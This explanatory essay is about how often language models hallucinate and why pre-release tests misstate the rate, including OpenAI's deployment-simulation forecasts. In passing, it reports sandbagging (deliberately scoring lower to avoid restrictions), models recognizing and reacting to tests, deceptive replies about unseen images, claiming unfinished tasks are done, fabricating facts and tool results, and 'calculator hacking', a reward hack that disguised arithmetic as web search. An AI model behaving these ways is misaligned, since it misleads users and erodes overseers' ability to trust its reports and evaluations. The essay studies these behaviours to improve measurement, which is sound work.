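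Sometimes a model hallucinates because a tool fails without warning. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay written by the model Claude and published by Hetzscholdt (2026), lists several ways that all or part of a file can fail to reach the model. A scanned PDF may contain no readable text, software may cut off a long document, or a link may lead to a login page. If the model receives no error message, it may write a summary based on the file name and what such documents usually contain. OpenAI's test with missing images gives some idea of how often models do this. OpenAI classed 87% of o3's replies and 9% of GPT-5's as deceptive.

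Losing access to web search can also greatly increase errors. On FActScore, a test that uses biographies, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* gives error rates of 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking and 5.7% for o3. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking and 24.2% for o3. OpenAI turned search off deliberately, so these figures only suggest what would happen if a search failed unnoticed mid-conversation.

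### Familiar names and missing facts

Research on the inner workings of models has found one reason why they answer some questions they should decline. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in 2024. The researchers broke its internal activity down into "features", patterns that tend to appear with a recognizable concept, and traced how the features strengthen or suppress one another.

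The researchers found that the model declines to answer by default. According to the full paper, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a group of "can't answer" features activates for almost any question in chat format, and unfamiliar names strengthen these features. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model did not recognize, the features stayed active and the model apologized that it had no record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

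To check that these features cause the behavior, the researchers changed them directly. When they activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave answers that suggested uncertainty.

The mechanism can go wrong because a model can recognize a name without knowing a particular fact about the person. The researchers asked Claude to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough,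 Claude declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

A user cannot see how strongly a name activates these features. The risk is greatest for people whose names the model has learned but whose details it has not, and which people those are depends on its training. These features can also respond to things other than knowledge. Later work on the Transformer Circuits Thread found that role-playing as a child strengthened an "I don't know" feature even though the model had learned the answer.

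This explanation is only partial. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the activity they replaced. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts. However, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes some supporting evidence from another model. Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Google's small model Gemma 2 2B and showed that they affect its behavior.

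### Certain and wrong

The trivia experiment in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* tested whether models are always unsure when they are wrong. If they were, a confidence score would reveal most errors. Simhi and colleagues found questions that a model could answer but got wrong after one of the introductions, then measured how certain it was of the wrong answers. They used three measures: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy, which reflects how much the meaning varies over repeated answers. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

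Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the certainty threshold, so the model was wrong with high certainty about something it could get right. Training a model to follow instructions made it more certain of its errors. After the school project introduction, about 20% of the errors from the basic version of Mistral-7B had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the version trained to follow instructions had a probability of at least 0.9. A model with 27 billion parameters was no better in this respect than one with 9 billion.

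These errors recurred more often than chance would predict. For the instruction-trained Mistral model on one set of questions, the high-certainty errors after the two introductions overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for randomly chosen groups of errors of the same size. Someone who has a list of such errors can therefore expect some of them to recur in a different context.

The 10% to 40% range is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the one in the question set. At least two of the paper's six examples of high-certainty errors are defensible answers. Asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, one model answered "species richness", the standard term, but the expected answer was "biodiversity". Asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, another named Molly Parker, who played her in the 2018 remake, but the expected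 answer was June Lockhart, from the original series. Other examples are plainly wrong. One model named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book, with a probability of 0.99.

In the follow-up, *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues tested whether the models had the missing knowledge by adjusting their internal activity to steer them toward correct answers. This reduced errors by up to 22% on questions the models had shown they could answer, but by less than 8% on the rest, as one would expect if the models knew only the first group of answers. High-certainty errors occurred in 9% to 43% of cases. Existing methods for reducing hallucination often missed them, and a detector built for them did only 1% to 5% better.

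### How far internal signals go

Errors nevertheless leave traces inside a model, and some are quite easy to detect. Cheang and colleagues had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual sentences, and tested how well internal signals separated right answers from wrong ones. They divided the errors into two kinds by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. If it changed a lot, the error was an "associated hallucination", based on something the model had learned about the subject, such as the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears alongside his name in training text. If the prediction changed little, the error was "unassociated", as when a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston says she was born in Portland.

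Cheang and colleagues scored each signal by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In LLaMA, the signals scored 0.86 to 0.93 for unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated ones. Mistral showed the same pattern. They conclude that the signals mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether the result is true.

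The researchers had the same difficulty when they trained LLaMA to decline to answer. After training on unassociated errors, it declined in 82% of new cases of that kind, but in only 28% of cases with associated errors, about the same rate as for correct answers (29.5%). When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined in only 33% of new cases of that kind.

Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors in the experiment. The share was about 29% for the most popular subjects, so it may be higher in real use, where people often ask about well-known subjects. The experiment used short factual sentences and two small models, and its results may not apply to long answers or to models that reason before replying.

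Even the better scores leave many individual cases uncertain. A signal with an AUROC of 0.93 might catch 85% of errors while flagging 15% of correct answers. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, it would flag about 43 errors and 143 correct answers. The flags would help users decide what to check first, but more than three quarters of them would be false. Most of these signals also require access to a model's internal activity, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have.

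### Newer models

More capable models do not always hallucinate less. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) reported that both new models hallucinated more than the older o1 on PersonQA, the company's test of publicly available facts about people. The last two rows of the table below follow from the first two if OpenAI calculated those as shares of all questions, as it does for SimpleQA.

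| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 25% | 36% | 57% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse, since smaller models know less. The result for o3 was more surprising because it also gave more right answers than o1. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong, and added that "more research is needed". The table suggests this was part of the cause. The share of wrong answers doubled from o1 to o3, but the error rate among attempted questions rose less, from 25% to 36%. Willison (2025) doubted that the result deserved so many headlines, since OpenAI had published few details of the test.

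The next generation reversed the trend. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking, which it describes as the successor to o3, in August 2025. Its error rates on FActScore were more than 80% lower than o3's, with or without search. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* shows that GPT-5's hallucination rate on SimpleQA rose from 49% to 52% between its August and October versions, while its accuracy fell from 46% to 44%.

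The next two releases were similar, with error rates rising and then falling. According to AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%*, OpenAI's tests on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations found false claims at a rate of 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of responses with a major error went from 7.3% to 8.8% and then 5.8%. According to FeedBagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.5 Instant reduced hallucinations on high-stakes prompts by more than 50%.

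A model with a lower hallucination rate may still make errors that people don't already know about. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues compared models from three developers and found that they answered different questions incorrectly, even when all of them had learned the answers. A tester who checks a new model only for its predecessor's known errors may therefore see an improvement and miss errors that the predecessor never made.

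## Why tests before release misstate the rate

A pre-release test can give a hallucination rate far from the one users will experience, even if the developer checks every answer correctly. The test may be too small to show a rare error, its questions may not resemble what people ask, or the model may run without the tools it will have in the finished product. Depending on the problem, the measured rate may be too low or too high.

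### Rare errors and small tests

Suppose a chatbot completes 1,000 test conversations without inventing a drug dose. If it invents one with probability *p* in each conversation, independently of the others, the chance of a clean result in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A clean run of 1,000 conversations is therefore consistent with an error rate as high as about 0.3%, or about 3,000 invented doses a day in a service that handles a million conversations a day.

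By the same calculation, a developer needs to test about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. With 1,000 conversations, the chance is 1%.

Medical researchers apply the rule to side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the investigators studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects. Thoroughness matters for hallucinations too, because a checker can mistake a false claim for a true one. If the checker catches only half the errors, the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*.

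Sample size is less of a problem for the overall hallucination rate, which is usually high enough to measure with a modest test. If 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen answers contain an error, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.8% to 6.5%. A larger test would narrow the interval, but it would still measure the wrong rate if its questions differed from the ones users ask.

### Forecasting rare failures from the riskiest queries

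A test can measure more than the number of failures. A query that got an acceptable reply may still have a small chance of producing a bad one, and testers can sometimes measure that chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used such measurements to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test.

The researchers estimate each test query's "elicitation probability", the probability that a reply will show the behavior in question. If the behavior is a specific piece of text, they can calculate this from the model's token probabilities. Otherwise they generate many replies and count how many show the behavior. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and take the ten highest scores. They then fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that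 score higher. Extending the line gives an estimate for queries too rare to appear in the test. They expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.03%, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 1.8%. Between these two points, −ln *p* halves from 8 to 4. Extending the straight line halves it again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 2 and then to 1. The riskiest query in 10,000 is therefore forecast to produce the failure about 14% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 37%.

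Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores were too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

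The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one failure in a deployment, and found that it can be high even when no single query is likely to cause one. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested misuse and misaligned actions, such as choosing the power-seeking option in a multiple-choice question, but not hallucination. The method might work for a particular kind of false statement if software could recognize it reliably, but it would take a lot of computation. In an experiment with free-form replies, the researchers generated at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries. Accuracy within a factor of ten also leaves a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would qualify if the true value were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

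A more basic limitation is that the test queries and the simulated deployment queries came from the same source, so the researchers did not study what happens when users ask kinds of questions that were not in the test.

### Questions that users don't ask

A model's overall error rate is a weighted average, *w*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + ..., where each *w* is the share of claims of one type and each *r* is the error rate for that type. Suppose a model is wrong in 1% of claims about well-known subjects and 30% of claims about obscure ones. If 10% of the claims it makes in real use are about obscure subjects, its error rate is 3.9%. The same model would have an error rate of 1.6% on a test with 2% obscure claims and 15.5% on a test with 50%.

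An average can also hide poor performance for one group of users. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. A test with 19 American questions for every Ethiopian one would give an accuracy of about 76%, far higher than someone asking about Ethiopia should expect.

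*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) found that, among 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, systems with strong benchmark scores often failed to be useful in practice. Good averages sometimes hid failures among minority groups and inexperienced users. Another recurring cause was that evaluators measured something convenient without evidence that it reflected the quality they cared about. These cases illustrate how tests mislead, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

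Letting a small group try a model before release provides more realistic questions, but the people who sign up may not resemble later users. Drug trials have the same problem. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, note that volunteers may be more health-conscious than other patients or have more advanced disease. A test written before release also can't cover events that happen afterward, and Bengio and colleagues list reliance on outdated information among the problems that may appear only in use.

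*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes splitting the gap between test and deployment performance into parts, one for each assumption behind the test, to find which assumptions matter most. A hospital could start with exam questions, replace them with questions from patients, then add the incomplete records that doctors work with, and measure the change in performance at each step. The size of each part depends on the order of the steps, so the paper recommends using the sizes only to rank the assumptions. An assumption that makes a large difference in several orders is worth testing before release.

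### Leaked questions

A model's training text may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. The model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers. Bengio and colleagues report that most developers do not track or disclose this "data contamination", so outsiders often can't tell how much of a score comes from memorization.

When benchmark questions leak into a model's training data, the measured hallucination rate can be too low. Suppose a model would answer 40% of a benchmark's questions wrong, but a fifth of the questions leaked and it now gets all of those right. If the leaked questions were as hard as the rest, the measured error rate falls to 32%, although the model is no more reliable on anything else. An evaluator can avoid this by writing new questions and keeping them private, though private questions can be just as unrepresentative of real use as public ones.

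### Short prompts, missing tools and a different product

Many benchmarks consist of single questions, while people often ask a chatbot several in a row. HalluHard tests longer exchanges. It starts with 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and another model adds two follow-up questions to each, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 30% of cases with web search and about 60% without it. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38.2% of cases with search.

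These rates are far above the 0.8% of claims that were false when OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations. The follow-up questions alone can't account for the difference, because HalluHard also uses difficult subjects and counts errors differently. To isolate the effect of conversation length, an evaluator would have to ask the same questions both separately and in one conversation.

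The effect of search is clearer because OpenAI ran the same tests with and without it. ChatGPT can search by default, but many programs that access the models directly do not use search. A test without search may therefore overstate ChatGPT's error rate, and a test with search may understate the rate in those programs.

A test may also leave out the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's first message. This probably matters less than leaving out a search tool. In its discussion of flattery by GPT-4o, OpenAI says that system prompts affect a model's output less than changes in post-training do.

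Companies that build on a model may retrain it after its developer has finished testing. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same, so someone relying on those scores would have missed the increase in errors.

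A chatbot's name may refer to several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, ChatGPT sent most questions to the faster gpt-5-main and harder ones to gpt-5-thinking, and switched to smaller versions once users reached their limits. On prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found errors in 9.6% of gpt-5-main's claims and 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's. The error rate users experienced therefore depended partly on which model ChatGPT chose, and the rate for gpt-5-thinking alone would have understated it for most of them.

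### Models that recognize a test

Some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on ability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use, a behavior researchers call "sandbagging". OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

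There is very little evidence that recognizing a test changes factual accuracy in particular. The most relevant evidence comes from the sandbagging experiments, which show that a model can give more wrong answers when it has a reason to. But those answers resemble deception more than hallucination, and an ordinary trivia test gives the model no such reason. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release, mentions that hallucinations have declined and that some models are getting better at recognizing tests, but it doesn't suggest that one caused the other.

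*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures across more than 30 open models and found a significant correlation only between test awareness and safety. In a separate experiment, the researchers altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B along a direction that distinguishes tests from real use. This changed its results on three tasks and slightly lowered its accuracy on tests of general ability. This drop may be a side effect of interfering with the model, so it is weak evidence that test awareness affects factual answers.

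Recognizing a test could still plausibly affect how often a model hallucinates. GPT-5-mini guessed far more often when Kalai and colleagues told it that wrong answers carried no penalty. A model that recognized a benchmark might guess more for the same reason, which would make the measured rate too high. Or it might check its work more carefully than usual, which would make the rate too low. Using real conversations as test material can reduce this problem. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that models tested with such material suspected a test about as often as they did in production.

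### Does testing underestimate hallucination?

Pre-release tests can overstate or understate how often a model hallucinates, although they are commonly criticized for making models look better than they are. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of such tests to predict reliably how useful or risky a system will be, and say that the tests often overstate usefulness because they omit much of the complexity of real tasks. The table shows the results OpenAI published for gpt-5-thinking in August 2025.

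| Test | What the rate counts | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, broad concepts | False claims | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| LongFact, specific people, places and things | False claims | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| FActScore, biographies | False claims | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| Prompts representative of ChatGPT use | False claims | 4.5% | Not reported |
| SimpleQA | Wrong answers | Not reported | 40% |

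If the ChatGPT prompts are the best available guide to real use, LongFact and FActScore understate the error rate by a factor of four to seven because they are too easy, and SimpleQA overstates it by a factor of nearly nine because it is deliberately hard.

Tests give different rates partly because some let the model choose which facts to include. LongFact asks for detailed answers on a subject, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people, so the model can stick to well-documented facts. SimpleQA asks for one particular fact, and OpenAI built it from questions that were difficult for earlier models. People who use ChatGPT make both kinds of request. They may ask for a general explanation of a disease, then for the year a drug for it went on sale.

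The lack of search explains only some of SimpleQA's high error rate. Turning search off multiplied gpt-5-thinking's errors on FActScore by 3.7, more than on either part of LongFact. If it did the same on the ChatGPT prompts, the error rate would rise from 4.5% to about 17%, still less than half the SimpleQA rate.

The 4.5% figure also comes from a test, which used prompts that people had written for earlier models. Users may ask a new model different questions. OpenAI describes one grading procedure for these prompts and another for LongFact and FActScore, so some of the difference between the rates may come from grading mistakes. These uncertainties could change the size of the gaps, but they are unlikely to explain a range from under 1% to 40%.

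Developers have a good reason to use hard tests even though they inflate error rates. If every model gets 99% of the questions right, the test can't show which model is better. OpenAI made one of its tests for prohibited content harder for this reason, and warned readers to expect lower scores. A hard hallucination test can be useful in the same way, as long as nobody reads its result as the share of ordinary answers that are wrong.

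Most of the examples in the *International AI Safety Report* are of tests that were too favorable. In one medical study, researchers examined more than 300,000 real interactions and found that models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses. The report gives three reasons for this gap: benchmarks may not measure the ability they are meant to, good scores do not ensure good behavior in use, and testers can't anticipate every way a model will fail. All three apply to hallucination, but we can't tell from them whether a particular benchmark will overstate or understate the rate.

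A test that misstates how often a behavior occurs may still predict a change in that rate from one model to the next. OpenAI used a fixed set of messages to test how much gpt-5-main flattered users or agreed with them too readily. The model's score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early trials on live traffic, the behavior fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, so the fixed test slightly underestimated the improvement. This is a single comparison and does not concern factual errors, for which the GPT-5 system card gives no figures from live traffic.

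## Forecasting error rates before release and checking them afterwards

A developer can check how well a test predicts real use by forecasting the rate of a problem before release and measuring it afterward. OpenAI tried this with deployment simulation, in which a new model continues real conversations that people had with an older one. The company announced the results in June 2026 and gives the details in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers forecast how often models would produce prohibited content or mislead users. They did not forecast ordinary factual errors, but the same steps could be used to forecast hallucination.

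### How the simulation works

The researchers start with recent conversations between users and the current model. They pick user messages at random and remove everything that came after each one. The new model then writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in the finished product. For example, if someone asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a tax form, GPT-5.4 might receive the first two questions with GPT-5.2's answers, then answer the third question itself.

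Next, the researchers run an automated audit of the new replies to find kinds of misbehavior not yet on their list, and they add any that matter. Graders are models that each check replies for a particular kind of misbehavior. The researchers freeze the graders' instructions at this point, because a stricter grader could later make the model look worse even if its behavior had not changed. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's replies to real users.

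The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions, which reason before replying. The users had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers removed identifying information. They left out business accounts, programs that access the models directly, and conversations with attached files. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven were kinds of prohibited content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were ways of misleading the user, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task.

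The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They later made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) contains forecasts that the company published before release. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. It expected other safeguards to stop some of these in actual use, so it lowered the forecast to 36.5. The rate measured after release was 63.4 per 100,000.

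### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of "challenging prompts", which are real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. This test covers nine categories of prohibited content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. The rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

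Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremism. No model had produced extremist content on those prompts, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers scored as wrong. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. Over all 27 comparisons, including those where the rate barely moved, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

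The forecast rates were usually about the right size. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. Across the 20 categories and three releases, the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and measured rates was 0.91.

For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome. This is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehavior are more than 100 times as common as others, and any method that gets their rates roughly right will score well. Using GPT-5.2's measured rates as the forecast gives a correlation of about 0.87.

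The researchers had predicted that the simulation would beat the simple assumption that the last model's rates persist, but overall it did not. When they scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of cases, the simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. By a simpler measure, the ratio between forecast and outcome, the simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

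A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so it can't use the simulation only where it works better. It does know which forecasts differ from the old model's rates. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and in five of those the rate moved in the predicted direction. Comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one is probably safer, because errors common to both can cancel. The researchers did this for the comparison with challenging prompts.

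The table shows five of the categories that involve misleading the user, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have completed a task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
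| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted false statements about tools very well; these became three times as common. But it predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose by a fifth. The registered comparison at first understated this failure because someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The researchers found and corrected the mistake after seeing the outcomes.

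### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a behavior that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for information. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what the developers wanted. Even if the arithmetic was right, a user might wrongly think the answer came from a web source.

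Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. When they later simulated GPT-5.1's release using conversations with GPT-5, their automated audit found it. Old conversations can reveal new behavior because the new model writes the replies. But calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would catch something rarer. The same kind of audit found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. If it catches every kind of misbehavior that appears at least ten times in the sample, as the researchers assumed, a new kind with a frequency above about one in 35,000 is unlikely.

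Calculator hacking also produced the largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 per 100,000, less than a sixth of GPT-5.2's. Instead, it rose to 35.2, more than three times GPT-5.2's rate and about 21 times the forecast.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. To separate these causes, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 again after its release, using the openings of its own conversations instead of GPT-5.2's. Suppose the original forecast was 20 per 100,000, the second simulation gives 30, and the rate in real use is 60. The change in conversations then accounts for a factor of 1.5 (30/20), and the environment for a factor of 2 (60/30). Multiplied together, they give the full error, a factor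 of 3 (60/20). If one factor makes the forecast too high and the other makes it too low, they partly cancel.

The environment was the main cause of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfect environment, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the real product's, and they say they have since fixed this. They also recommend using the most recent conversations, since rates can vary within a single release.

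Tools are harder to reproduce because their results depend on things outside the conversation. A web search may return different pages a month later, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding tasks by OpenAI staff, the researchers had another language model simulate the tool results. At first, when a model was shown a real and a simulated version and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the 50% expected from guessing, when the model simulating the tools could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only network services.

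### Whether models recognize the simulation

Models can easily recognize conventional tests. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". According to OpenAI, it also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. Many of the real conversations it misclassified involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

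A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about being tested while answering, so the researchers also examined its written reasoning. GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests. It reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of samples from conventional tests. On all three measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

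In this experiment GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, but in a forecast a new model has to continue an older model's. A later simulation with newer models was less reassuring. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of 54,218 simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI gives this comparison less weight because several models had produced the original traffic. It prefers a test in which a model was asked to pick out the real version and chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time.

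### A version for outsiders

Only developers have recent private conversations, but outside researchers can run a similar simulation with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The participants agreed to share their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the resulting rates with those measured in ChatGPT. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the researchers used recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

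Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that WildChat even reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real-world rate. But the collection is old and its conversations are short. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Predictions from WildChat were much worse for the six categories, including fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to tool use and long tasks.

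Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers, but they had no private data from the other three companies to check the results against.

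### What a forecast of factual errors would need

The category of fabricated facts covers only a small part of hallucination, because the grader counts a false statement only if the model's own reasoning indicates that it is untrue. A wrong birthday does not count if the reasoning contains no sign that the date is wrong. For GPT-5.2, the measured rate was 268 per 100,000 replies, or about 0.27%. OpenAI's separate factuality test, which used prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations, found a major error in 5.8% of the same model's responses, about 22 times the rate for fabricated facts. The prompts and graders differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much the category leaves out.

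OpenAI writes that deployment simulation could estimate any property of a model in use. For factual errors, the grader would have to check claims against outside sources instead of looking for admissions in the model's reasoning. Because those sources change, the grader's results could change even if its instructions stayed the same. A simulated reply naming a country's prime minister might be correct when the new model writes it and wrong by the time the grader runs again, so the grader should judge each reply by what was true when the model wrote it.

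The simulation would also need a realistic web search. Models make more errors without search, so a simulated search that often failed could make the forecast much too high. The sample should include conversations with attached files, which OpenAI's study excluded, because misreporting a document is a common kind of hallucination. The openings contain the old model's answers, and if one of those is false, the new model may repeat an error it might never have made itself. OpenAI's researchers saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several replies in a row, but they were not measuring factual accuracy.

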